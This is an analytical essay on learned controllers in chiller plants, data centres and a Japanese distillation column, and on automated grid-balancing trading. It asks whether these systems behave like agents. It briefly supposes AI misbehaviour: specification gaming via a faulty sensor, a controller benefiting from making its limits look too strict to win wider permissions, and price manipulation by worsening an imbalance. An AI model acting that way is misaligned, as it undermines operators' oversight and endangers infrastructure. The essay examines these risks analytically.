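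The team gave BCOOLER 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the readings that would follow. It could not break the action limits, because it excluded every combination of actions that violated one. The limits on readings were harder to enforce because they concerned the future. Whether the supply water stays below 45 °F, for example, depends partly on the weather. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, find the same difference in electricity grids, where restricting a program's actions is easy and the main difficulty is keeping the grid's next state safe.

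Facility managers could tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to write down every unacceptable one as an inequality. One temperature limit used nested minimums and maximums to combine several measurements with values the managers had chosen. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action.

The sequence of operations then took back control. It also did so if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, and staff could switch BCOOLER off whenever its recommendations worried them. Trane had to flip a switch by hand to return control to BCOOLER.

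### Choosing among 100,000 candidates

BCOOLER made its predictions with an ensemble of ten neural networks, which had the same design but started from different random weights and received the training data in different orders. Each network took 62 numbers, the 50 readings and 12 proposed settings, and returned 25 predictions for the next 15 minutes. One was the plant's average power, and the other 24 were the highest or lowest values that the readings with limits would reach. The team retrained the networks every day, although a month of operation supplied only about 10,000 examples.

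Every five minutes, BCOOLER generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that met the action limits. Most were close to the current settings, with a few larger changes mixed in. The networks predicted the results of each candidate $a$, and the spread between their answers served as a measure of uncertainty. For a reading with an upper limit $u$, BCOOLER kept the candidate only if

$$\mu_c(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_c(a)\le u,$$

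where $\mu_c$ is the networks' average prediction for that reading, $\sigma_c$ is the spread and $\alpha$ sets the safety margin. A candidate about which the networks disagreed therefore had to stay further from the limit. Among those that remained, BCOOLER usually chose the one with the smallest value of

$$\mu_E(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_E(a),$$

where the subscript $E$ stands for the plant's energy use.

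In about one decision in twenty, BCOOLER explored instead, and greater uncertainty improved a candidate's score. Suppose the networks predict 500 kW for one combination with a spread of 5, and 490 kW for a less familiar one with a spread of 20. With $\alpha=1$, the usual scores are 505 and 510, so BCOOLER takes the first combination, which has the lower score. When it explores, the scores are 495 and 470, and the second is more likely to be chosen. The plant may use more energy for a few minutes, but the networks get data they lacked.

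Exploration was the closest BCOOLER came to giving up immediate performance for a later benefit. But it did not calculate the value of the information it would gain, because engineers had fixed how often it explored.

The controller otherwise looked only 15 minutes ahead, so it could not account for the power saved in the afternoon by chilling a building in the morning. The Indiana controllers planned a full day ahead. Choosing how many chillers to run required looking further than 15 minutes, because chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Before turning one off, the controller had to estimate whether the others could provide enough cooling for the next two hours. Luo and colleagues handled that choice with a hand-written rule based on engineering knowledge and past data. They left out decisions about the order in which chillers start and stop, because the effects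 last for weeks.

People, directly or through rules they wrote, still made the decisions that required looking furthest ahead. BCOOLER's learned part could combine many settings, but it used a shorter time horizon than an ordinary predictive controller for a house.

### The early model that ignored its own actions

BCOOLER's networks at first learned to predict energy use without learning how to reduce it. Their early training data came from the sequence of operations, which always produced the same settings in the same circumstances and kept many of them almost constant. The networks could achieve a low prediction error from the weather and the building's demand alone. When Luo and colleagues varied the proposed settings, the predictions often did not change.

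A forecast like this is useless for choosing an action because it gives all 100,000 candidates nearly the same score. The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal the fault, so the team wrote tests that a network would fail if it missed relationships engineers already understood, such as the effect of the number of running chillers on power use. One chiller uses less power than two at a cooling load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of heat), but two use less than one at 800 tons.

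Luo and colleagues reduced the number of inputs and gave different predictions their own parts of the network. This sometimes increased the overall prediction error, but they accepted that to get a model that responded to actions. They also trained only on BCOOLER's own records and discarded the old controller's, which held about ten times as much data. BCOOLER had varied its settings, so its records could show what happened when, for example, an extra condenser pump ran.

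The Indiana house had a milder version of this problem. Mulayim and colleagues trained their learning controller on a month of data with mostly constant setpoints. The predictive controller's data included the occupants' night setbacks, which made the house cool and reheat every day and so revealed how it responded.

The early networks also show why a learned model doesn't by itself make a system goal-directed. A controller that relied on them would have failed Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test, however accurate its forecasts, because its choices hardly depended on the effects of its actions.

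### Three months of alternating days

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER at a university, where the plant cooled several buildings, and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They alternated daily between BCOOLER and the sequence of operations for three months at each site. They dropped the first two hours after every handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and similar demand for cooling.

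BCOOLER reduced energy use by about 9% at the university and 13% at the commercial building. It kept readings within their limits about as often as the old controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the team then corrected those limits with Trane.

The alternating days make this better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but two sites are a small sample. Both tests took place between the hot and cold seasons, and BCOOLER saved most in cooler weather and at low demand, when the machines had capacity to spare. Savings over a whole year could therefore be smaller. But engineers had tuned the old controllers while preparing the sites, so BCOOLER might save more at a typical, less carefully run plant.

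The savings also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, software fixes or the arrival of autumn could explain this, but they could not separate the three. They also could not tell which of their many adjustments to the algorithm had helped, since that would have required running different versions side by side for long periods. All the researchers worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, the companies that built and tested the system.

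The reward also left out the energy used by the fans that blew air over the coils, though it counted the energy used by the plant that made the cold water. Warmer water saves power at the chiller but can make those fans use more, which would have been a side effect of pursuing the reward. Luo and colleagues do not report that this happened.

### Behaviour that could look agent-like

BCOOLER often ran the cooling towers harder than the old controller did. The towers used more power, but the plant as a whole used less, because the chillers need less power when the towers supply colder water. For example, if the towers draw 10 kW more and the chillers 20 kW less, the plant saves 10 kW. The old controller had held the tower water at a constant setpoint, while BCOOLER adjusted the setpoint to conditions and on average set it lower.

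This resembles an investment, but it takes very little foresight because the energy saving comes at almost the same time as the extra energy use. It does show that the learned model found a trade-off the old rules had missed. If "use the least energy within the limits" predicted BCOOLER's choices well, Orseau and colleagues' calculation would probably favour calling it an agent, as with AlphaGo.

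BCOOLER's handling of faulty sensors looks even cleverer. At one point a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. When the chiller was set to 45 °F, the main sensor read 43 °F, so the water was colder than necessary. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F, and the main sensor read 45 °F.

Luo and colleagues count this as a correction for miscalibration, and it saved energy. But BCOOLER had learned how the two readings were related, not which sensor was right. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same choice would have sent out water 2 °F warmer than the managers intended, while the measured temperature still met their limit. That would be specification gaming without any intent to deceive. The gas regulators in Lawrence and the pumps at Taum Sauk also acted on the readings they had. A learned model can correct for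 a bad sensor only if some other trustworthy measurement enters the objective or the limits.

The most suggestive episodes involve BCOOLER's permissions. Luo and colleagues regularly compared its decisions with those of the old controller. Several times they found that the old controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have taken if its limits had allowed it. The team and Trane then relaxed the limits, so BCOOLER ended up with more freedom than it had started with. A resource-seeking system would try to get wider permissions, among other things.

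But people noticed the mismatch and changed the limits. BCOOLER's networks predicted power, temperatures and flows over the next 15 minutes. They made no predictions about the staff and had no way to ask them for anything. The same events would deserve more suspicion if a program could predict, over weeks, how engineers would respond to its choices, because it might then benefit from making its limits look too strict.

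Luo and colleagues report no case in which BCOOLER gathered resources outside the channels its designers had given it. That alone is weak evidence that it didn't, because they were measuring energy and comfort, not looking for that behaviour. The design is stronger evidence, because BCOOLER couldn't use any of its 12 settings to obtain money, computing power or access to another system, and no reward depended on its staying in control after the next few minutes.

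BCOOLER comes closer to passing Kenton and colleagues' test than a controller with a fixed model. Chillers get dirty and then work better after cleaning, and sensors drift until somebody recalibrates them. Daily retraining let BCOOLER change its policy after such events. Its networks were fixed within each day, however, so it could not have learned from a sudden fault until the next retraining.

### The link with Google's data centres

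BCOOLER grew out of work on cooling Google's own data centres. Google reported in 2016 that recommendations from neural networks had cut cooling energy there by 40%. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues criticised that claim in 2018 for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Also in 2018, Gamble and Gao described a newer system that controlled the cooling autonomously.

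Whether the 2018 system used reinforcement learning is disputed. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case without a public primary source showing that it was not simply predictive control. Rawat accepts the Trane trials, but as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

Luo and colleagues write that BCOOLER's core algorithm is "similar" to the one in Google's data centres. Because this comes from the companies involved, it is decent evidence that the earlier system also learned to value actions from its own operating data. The evidence is limited to that one word, though, as their paper doesn't give the earlier system's details or results. The differences they mention are that BCOOLER controlled several chillers and had many more limits, and that demand changes more quickly in a commercial building than in a data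 centre.

Whether BCOOLER is labelled predictive control or reinforcement learning may matter less than the dispute suggests. Mulayim and colleagues call the boundary between predictive control and model-based reinforcement learning "blurry", and BCOOLER sits close to it. Like a predictive controller, it scored possible actions by their forecast results and picked the best. It differed mainly in judging a single action instead of a planned sequence and in learning to forecast from its own trials. Calling it predictive control would not make it less of an agent, because that depends more on how far ahead it looked, what it could change and whether it kept learning.

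### Learned cooling control in 2025 and 2026

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* that most data centres still cool their server rooms with separate, hand-tuned PID controllers. They replaced some of these controllers in a commercial data centre in China with their own program, which ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024. It controlled the fan speed and water valve of up to 11 air-cooling units in each of two server rooms, or up to 22 settings per room.

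"Offline" means that the program learned from existing records and did not experiment on the servers. Its reward for each step was

$$r=r_0-\beta_1\sum_m f_m^3-\beta_2\sum_n \ln\!\left(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\right)-\beta_3\sum_m o_m-\beta_4\sum_m \ln\!\left(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\right).$$

Here $f_m$ and $o_m$ are the fan speed and valve opening of unit $m$, $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving it, and $T_n$ is the temperature at sensor $n$ in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers. The logarithms stay near zero while a temperature is well below its threshold $\rho$ and grow steadily as the temperature rises above it. The constant $r_0$ keeps the reward positive, and the $\beta$ weights set the importance of each part.

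A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, which explains much of what the program did. A fan at half speed uses an eighth of the power, so two fans at half speed can move as much air as one at full speed for a quarter of the energy. Zhan and colleagues observed that their program slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly wider. Savings also tended to rise as they let it control more units.

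Zhan and colleagues report 14% to 21% better energy efficiency and no breach of the temperature limits. They measure efficiency as the energy used by the air-cooling units divided by the energy used by the servers. In one room, this ratio fell from about 4.4% to 3.4%, so the saving was about 1% of the energy the servers used. The measure leaves out the machinery that chills the water, whose load can rise when the valves open wider. The reward included a penalty for valve opening, but the published savings don't account for this extra load. Zhan and colleagues expect the extra energy use to be marginal.

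The strongest results also compare a few days in autumn with parts of two days in May. In a longer and more convincing test, the program ran four units for 14 days, the PID controllers ran the same units for the next 14, and the program used less energy at every level of server load. Global Data Solutions helped fund the work and supplied four of the paper's authors, so this is not independent evidence either.

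Zhan and colleagues also tried other learning methods on a small test rig with 22 servers. Two of the more aggressive ones saved energy but let the cold air exceed its temperature limit. Su and colleagues warn that penalties in a reward can encourage a program to respect a limit but cannot guarantee that it will. Optimizing for a good score can explain what those controllers did, without assuming they had any other goal.

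The widest check on such claims is *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 104 papers on tests in real homes and commercial buildings. The reviewers judge that 71% of the papers used methods that may give unreliable estimates. In the rest, cost savings averaged 13% in commercial buildings and 16% in homes, with longer tests given more weight. BCOOLER's savings look plausible beside those figures. Only 13 of the 104 papers reported the costs or discussed the difficulties of installing and running the systems. Neither predictive control nor reinforcement learning had spread widely in the industry.

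Heat drawn from neighbouring rooms can greatly inflate reported savings. Khabbazi and Kircher consider a square room with two outside walls that insulate twice as well as the inner ones, and calculate that with steady prices the true saving is a third of the reported one. Researchers had known about such heat flows since the 1990s, and one team responded in 2002 by extending its controller to the whole building.

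There is less evidence from homes. Before the Indiana trial, Mulayim and colleagues found only 43 days of published tests of reinforcement learning in residential buildings, 30 of them from one 2025 experiment in Switzerland. They also describe a comparison in a commercial test building where predictive control saved over 50% and reinforcement learning saved 48%. The failures there often came from lost communication between computers rather than from the control algorithms.

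Little had changed by September 2026. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from working installations. It notes that learned controllers have performed worse in the field when conditions changed, and that simulations with simplified demand tend to exaggerate savings.

The lack of alarming behaviour also reflects where people have been willing to try these systems. Su and colleagues find that reinforcement learning is rarely used on real energy systems, and then mostly in low-risk settings such as building management. Rawat finds that in confirmed industrial uses, the learned program handles one narrow part of an established system. A good record under those conditions is at least as much evidence for limiting the systems in these ways as it is for the learning.

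BCOOLER sensed 50 quantities and changed 12 settings in one plant. It predicted 15 minutes ahead with neural networks that it retrained daily on its own data. Its objective left out the building's fans, but no one reported harm there. The Chinese program sensed about 80 quantities and set fans and valves by a rule it had learned from past records. Researchers observed it using more chilled water, which its reward penalized but its published savings left out.

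## A learned controller in a Japanese chemical plant

In January 2022, a learned program began moving valves directly on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, whereas BCOOLER had adjusted setpoints and left the machines' own feedback loops unchanged. The program used an algorithm called FKDPP, which the instrument maker Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. At the time, the column belonged to the chemical company JSR, whose synthetic rubber business became ENEOS Materials that April.

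### Running a plant close to its limits

Chemical plants had optimisers long before they had learned controllers. Engineers often use the term "advanced process control" for the predictive layer beneath the economic optimiser. This layer is multivariable if it coordinates many measurements and actuators at once. When announcing the Yokkaichi test, Yokogawa (2022) said that advanced process control reduces swings in the process, which lets a plant run closer to its limits.

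Suppose a product may contain at most 0.50% impurity, and making it purer takes more steam. If the impurity varies by 0.20 percentage points either way, operators must aim for 0.30%. A controller that cuts the variation to 0.05 points can aim for 0.45% and save steam. An economic optimiser will usually settle at a limit like this, because otherwise it could gain by going further. Any program that maximises a number within limits does this, with or without a learned model, though from outside it may look like single-minded pursuit of output. The smaller margin also gives operators less time to react when something goes wrong, and nobody had put a monetary value on that time.

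Operators also have to watch for conditions that the model does not fit. Yokogawa says that advanced process control works poorly during rapid vaporisation and large changes in raw materials or machinery. When rain suddenly cools a plant, experienced operators may have to take over from the automatic control. Yokogawa was promoting an alternative, but the difficulty is real, as a standard test reactor shows. In this reactor, substance A turns into the desired product B, which then turns into unwanted C. At a slow flow, much of B has time to become C, while at a fast flow, A leaves before it reacts. Increasing the flow therefore raises the concentration of B to a peak and then lowers it. A controller with a straight-line model fitted on one side of the peak would adjust the flow in the wrong direction on the other. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026) uses a simulation of this reactor to test a predictive controller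 that also learns the long-term value of the state each action leads to.

Much of the work in such plants is still manual. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023), Yokogawa vice president Hiroshi Tanoguchi said many customers estimate that 50% to 70% of their control points run automatically, though he knew of no accurate survey.

### Two valves on a butadiene column

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. The one at Yokkaichi purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. The column is heated partly by steam and partly by waste heat from other processes, and the supply of waste heat varies. Product quality falls if the liquid level in the column fluctuates too much.

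The plant already used PID and multivariable predictive control, according to the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021). Neither could manage this column well, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, gave that figure at Yokogawa's 2026 users' conference, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa. He said the company deliberately chose a task that conventional control had not solved.

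The program's inputs included the feed to the column, temperatures and the amount of product. Yokogawa's Karthik Gopalakrishnan also lists the outdoor temperature as an input in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). The program's outputs were positions for the two valves, so it was not a supervisory controller.

### How the algorithm learns

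FKDPP (factorial kernel dynamic policy programming) is a reinforcement learning method adapted from one that the Nara researchers had used to train robots. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related method that approximates the kernel differently.

"Factorial" refers to splitting a large choice into smaller ones. Ten valves with ten positions each have ten billion combinations, but if the program can score each valve separately, it has only 100 positions to score. A kernel measures how similar two situations are, so the program can apply what it learned from one set of readings to similar ones.

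Dynamic policy programming keeps a preference score $\Psi(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, and favours actions with high scores. In its standard form, it updates the scores after a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$:

$$\Psi_{n+1}(s,a)=\Psi_n(s,a)-\bar\Psi_n(s)+r+\gamma\,\bar\Psi_n(s').$$

Here $\bar\Psi$ is an average over the available actions, weighted towards the best ones, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The first two terms carry over how far above or below average the action was in earlier rounds, so one misleading trial cannot easily overturn what the program has learned. This helps when data are scarce.

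Zhu and colleagues tested their version only in a simulator. Without a model of the plant, it learned to produce more vinyl acetate and performed about as well as an advanced model-based controller. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) describes a simulated vinyl acetate plant that has eight sections and recycles two of its raw materials, which gives an idea of the difficulty.

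Yokogawa says FKDPP needs only about 30 learning trials. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, attributes this to the knowledge of plant control that the company built into it. Engineers also chose the reward. In Yokogawa's 2023 announcement of the controller's formal adoption, Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute calls reward function design the key to reinforcement learning. Neither that announcement nor the 2022 one gives the reward formula, so outsiders cannot calculate how much variation in the level the controller would allow to save a tonne of steam.

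Once trained, the program picks an action based on the current readings, without forecasting. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) lists this as an advantage over predictive control, because most of the computation happens beforehand. The program may still move the valves in ways that bring benefits only later, because its training in a simulator gave weight to later rewards. A thermostat on a timetable similarly relies on planning done in advance.

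### From the simulator to the valves

Yokogawa built the simulator from the plant's design information and trained the program in it. This protected the real column, but the program could have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. Engineers therefore checked its choices against a year of past operating data and then against live readings, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with them.

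For the next six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. Sakura said the team went back to training the program if they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy saving. The project took 18 months, from August 2020 to February 2022.

When the program took direct control, fixed rules limited its outputs. Sakura said the AI model was never the only safety barrier. The plant's alarms and emergency shut-off devices stayed active, and so did its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Operators could also stop the program and return to ordinary control.

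The team also followed Japanese government guidelines on the reliability of AI in plants. *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, from Japan's fire and disaster agency (FDMA), links the guidelines' reliability checks to established methods of hazard analysis. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a Yokogawa manager and a JSR manager who set up the project had both sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines. They presumably understood the guidelines well, but the team's use of them was not an outside review. In its example of a different system, by ENEOS Corporation and Preferred Networks, the Liaison Council states that the program should signal when conditions lie outside its training range. The council does not list this safeguard for the Yokkaichi column.

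### Results at Yokkaichi

The program ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, until a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's Kenji Hasegawa writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that ENEOS Materials had set 30 days as the minimum for success. The companies say operators never had to take over and all the butadiene met its specification.

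The test resumed after the shutdown and continued for almost a year before the companies announced formal adoption in March 2023. They reported stable operation while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and a 40% cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the announcement, which later accounts often leave out, the 40% figure covers only the steam previously used to hold the liquid level. If that were a quarter of the column's steam, for example, the saving would be 10% of the total.

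The vendor and its customer reported these results, and their trial had a weaker design than BCOOLER's. They compared the program with earlier manual operation instead of alternating the two, so changes in feedstock or equipment could account for some of the saving. The comparison also does not show whether FKDPP would beat a newly designed predictive controller. Still, the customer has used the program routinely for years and could switch it off, which is decent evidence that it works.

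The claim that the controller tolerates changes to the plant is less certain. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. In a later customer story, the company said that a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. These accounts conflict if they refer to the same shutdown, but they may refer to different ones.

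Plant staff recalled that during the 35 days, several operators telephoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the program, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff explained that the program could work both valves at once, which a person could not do. They later came to trust it and learn from its moves. But an operator who cannot tell a good unfamiliar move from a mistake is a poor safeguard, so the fixed limits and the six months of review matter more.

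### Aramco's gas plant and later products

*Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, October 2025) reported a larger installation at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several FKDPP programs control a unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. A liquid called amine absorbs these gases, and steam then drives them out so the amine can be reused. Yokogawa trained the programs in a simulator and introduced them in three phases. Initial results showed 10% to 15% lower amine and steam use and about 5% lower electricity use, but the detailed evaluation was still under way.

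"Agent" here has its usual reinforcement learning meaning, a program that acts and receives a reward. It does not imply that the program has a wide choice of actions. Using several agents adds a risk that was absent at Yokkaichi, because their actions could become coupled, as those of Spain's power plants were. Gas Processing News calls the programs coordinated, while Gopalakrishnan described them as working independently. If each has its own reward, coordination between them matters more than the quality of any one program.

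Gopalakrishnan also described a trial at a Japanese brewery that cut fermentation from 336 hours to 240. He said projects usually take one to two years. Installation may become easier, because Yokogawa (2026) included AI functions as standard in the version of its CENTUM plant control system that went on sale on 19 November 2026. A shorter project would have a drawback, however, if it also shortened the period in which operators review the program's choices.

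### What "autonomous" means here

Yokogawa calls a controller autonomous if it works out the best method of control by itself and can handle, "to a certain extent", situations it has not encountered before. At Yokkaichi, this meant choosing positions for two valves based on a reward function that engineers had written. The program could not add a third valve or change its reward function, and it could not use the valves to stop an operator from switching it off.

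The plant's staff describe engineers building new versions of the controller and keeping the old one as a fallback. Although Yokogawa mentions a capacity for self-learning in its publicity, the running controller therefore appears to have had a fixed policy, and it would not be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test. Still, as with BCOOLER, one might predict its unusual valve movements better from a goal such as "keep the level steady and use the waste heat" than from any short mechanical description.

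The program came closest to resource seeking when it drew as much waste heat as possible. But engineers provided that heat for the column and rewarded its use, and the program could not store it for another purpose. The level limits also kept the column from becoming much of a reservoir, since staff say the model keeps the level within 5% of its target. If another unit could have used the same heat, some of the steam saved at the column would have been offset by extra heating elsewhere. The published figures do not show whether this happened.

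Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. This doesn't rule out other faults, such as a bad sensor or a lost connection. ENEOS Materials runs the plant and Yokogawa maintained the AI system during the test, so they would be the first to know of a failure, and the public would probably depend on them to disclose it. The explosions in Massachusetts and the Iberian blackout led to public investigations, but an upset that an interlock stopped in time might appear only in the plant's own records. The companies' accounts mention no failure, but this is only weak evidence about how often learned process controllers go wrong.

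The Yokkaichi controller sensed flows, temperatures and other process readings, and moved two valves. It followed a policy it had learned in a simulator and made no forecasts while running. Staff observed that operators at first could not tell whether its valve movements were safe, and its reward function probably did not measure this.

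## Automated trading on grid imbalance in the Netherlands and Belgium

The learned controllers at Yokkaichi and in the cooling plants each worked inside one site. Trading programs earn money by changing how much power batteries, wind farms and power stations exchange with the public grid. Each change alters the measurements that other trading programs react to. In the Netherlands, these reactions have made the national power balance swing by a gigawatt within minutes. Researchers have separately calculated that a hypothetical battery could earn more by briefly worsening an imbalance to move the price.

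### What an imbalance price rewards

Electricity companies in Europe submit a schedule for every quarter-hour and rarely keep to it exactly. The transmission system operator, TenneT in the Netherlands and Elia in Belgium, makes up the difference with reserves. These are power stations, batteries and large consumers that offer to change their output or consumption at a stated price, and the operator uses the cheapest offers first. It then charges or pays each company for deviating from its schedule at the imbalance price, which depends mainly on what the reserves cost.

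If the same price applies to surpluses and shortages, a company can profit from being off schedule in the direction that helps balance the grid. Suppose a 40 MW wind farm has sold 10 MWh for a quarter-hour at €30 per MWh. The grid has too much power, and the imbalance price is −€200 per MWh. If the wind farm keeps running, it earns €300 from its sale. If it stops, it has to buy the missing 10 MWh at the imbalance price, which is negative, so it receives €2,000 on top of the €300. A battery could earn money in the same quarter-hour by charging.

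Traders call this passive balancing, because they act on the price without an instruction from the grid operator. Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026), in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*, describe how it began in Belgium. The operator there, Elia, used to charge different prices for surpluses and shortages, so companies that happened to help the grid by deviating from their schedules often returned to schedule when the grid was under most strain. After Elia introduced a single price in January 2012, greenhouse owners with small generators began to follow the price and provided up to 200 MW of support. Elia had not planned this, but later changed its contracts to encourage it.

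Belgium has added about 14 GW of renewable capacity since 2009, more than its peak demand, and its imbalances are back at their 2009 level. Passive balancing probably explains only part of this. Germany does not formally allow it, yet halved its reserves while its wind and solar capacity grew sixfold. Tolstrup and colleagues report that researchers mostly attribute Germany's success to better forecasts, cooperation between its operators and a market where companies can trade until shortly before delivery. They also think German companies balance passively anyway, because a ban is hard to enforce.

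Traders can help correct a grid imbalance only if they know its direction. Elia publishes a provisional price every minute. TenneT publishes the balance delta, the total correction it is requesting from its reserves. According to the *Codebesluit transparantie dubbele prijsstelling onbalansverrekening*, a decision by the Dutch energy regulator ACM, TenneT calculates this figure every four seconds but publishes it once a minute.

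The Dutch price is normally the most extreme price TenneT paid for automatic reserves in the direction that set the price. But sometimes TenneT has to correct in both directions within a quarter-hour, and the balance delta both rises and falls. That quarter-hour is in "regulation state 2" and has two prices. Companies that are short pay the high price and companies with a surplus get the low one, so most departures from schedule lose money.

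### Gigawatt swings on the Dutch grid

On 26 March 2025, Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch network operators, asked ACM to limit how fast equipment may react to the balance delta. The request included measurements from one morning when the national imbalance swung with an amplitude of 1 GW between 8 and 10 a.m. During those two hours, four large sites switched on and off very quickly and at the same moments, which made weather an unlikely explanation.

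The average swings had also grown. Netbeheer Nederland compared the imbalance in each minute with the average for its quarter-hour. The typical difference rose from about 40 MW in November and December 2023 to about 60 MW in July and August 2024, though greater solar output in summer may explain some of the rise. On extreme days, 75% of quarter-hours were in regulation state 2.

The Netherlands shares its grid frequency with most of the continent, and operators elsewhere complained to TenneT about the effect of the swings. *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (Lips and Lens, 2025) quotes TenneT's November 2024 warning that the swings "pose a risk to the system stability of the entire continent". Netbeheer Nederland reported no outage or damage, but said that extreme swings could put the grid into an emergency state.

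The oscillation from Florida in 2019 began with a bad connection in one plant. The Dutch swings needed no fault at all.

### How the overshoot builds up

A simplified example, which leaves out TenneT's reserves, reproduces the swings. The grid has a steady surplus of 300 MW, and traders control 800 MW of wind farms that they can switch off within a minute. All the traders switch their farms off if the latest published figure shows a surplus and back on if it shows a shortage. The figures appear two minutes late.

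Two minutes after the surplus begins, it appears in the published figures and all the wind farms switch off. The grid now has a shortage of 500 MW. For another two minutes the figures show the old surplus, so the wind farms stay off. Then the shortage appears in the figures, the wind farms all switch back on, and the surplus of 300 MW returns. The cycle repeats every four minutes.

Any one trader's reaction would have helped if the others had done nothing. With only 200 MW of wind farms, the surplus would have fallen to 100 MW and stayed there. The problem comes from the traders' combined reaction, which no single trader can see or control.

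In practice, TenneT's reserves can add to the swing. TenneT told the industry that it cannot make them respond faster than 20% of their capacity a minute, so they may still be cutting output after the surplus has become a shortage. TenneT then has to reverse them, and by the time they catch up, the traders may have switched again.

The traders and the published figures form a feedback loop with a delayed measurement, and the loop's gain is the total capacity that reacts. If a heating controller oscillates because its gain is too high, an engineer can turn the gain down. Here, though, the gain rises whenever another company connects a fast battery. Elia's price formula has something like a thermostat's deadband. When the imbalance is within 25 MW either way, the price is neutral, so traders have little reason to react.

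### Slower data and slower machines

On 3 December 2024, TenneT increased the publication delay to five minutes, expecting fewer traders to react to older figures. It called this a temporary measure. By February it had seen some improvement, but the swings were still larger than it could comfortably manage. A longer delay normally makes a feedback loop less stable, so the measure depends on fewer traders reacting.

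Netbeheer Nederland's proposal of March 2025 would also have limited how fast a unit could change its output in response to the balance delta. The limit was 20% of the unit's capacity a minute, or 100 MW a minute for units above 500 MW. The 20% figure matched the speed of TenneT's reserves. The limit would not have applied to a company following an operator's instruction or correcting its own schedule.

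Adding these remedies to the example gives the following results:

| Fast capacity | Publication delay | Limit on speed | Largest shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 2 minutes | none | none |
| 800 MW | 2 minutes | none | 500 MW |
| 800 MW | 5 minutes | none | 500 MW |
| 800 MW | 2 minutes | 20% a minute | 320 MW |
| 1,600 MW | 2 minutes | 20% a minute | 640 MW |
| 800 MW | 5 minutes | 20% a minute | 500 MW |

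The speed limit helps because the figures show the shortage before all the wind farms are off. With 800 MW and a two-minute delay, the traders keep switching off 160 MW a minute for two minutes after the surplus has gone, which leaves a shortage of 320 MW. With a five-minute delay the limit no longer helps, because at 20% a minute the traders can switch off all the wind farms in that time. The real remedies could work better than this, because some traders would stop reacting and TenneT's reserves would have more time to follow.

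The trade associations Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL agreed that the swings were a problem but advised against the limit. They put the swings at 1 to 1.5 GW within a few minutes and argued that growth in solar, wind and storage would bring them back even with a limit of 20% a minute. The fifth row of the table supports this. They also regarded fast equipment as "a feature and not a bug" and wanted a reserve product that would pay for speed under TenneT's control. TenneT answered that this product would help the grid's frequency but not its balance.

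Their other main objection concerned enforcement. Nobody knew exactly which companies were causing the swings, and it is difficult to prove that a unit changed its output because of the balance delta. Voluntary restraint had already failed. TenneT had asked companies several times to keep to 20%, and some had refused to do so without a binding rule because their competitors might not comply.

ACM never decided on the proposal, which Netbeheer Nederland withdrew in a letter dated 15 January, *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid* (2026). ACM did not see how the operators would check which units were reacting to the published figures. The association promised to file a broader proposal during 2026 that would deal better with enforcement, but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

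### Large generators, large batteries and home batteries

The public evidence points most clearly to large producers. Netbeheer Nederland called producers' visible behaviour irresponsible, though it did not name the four sites it measured or say what equipment they used. It saw fast switching mostly when the price for reducing output was low, which is when a wind or solar farm earns most by stopping.

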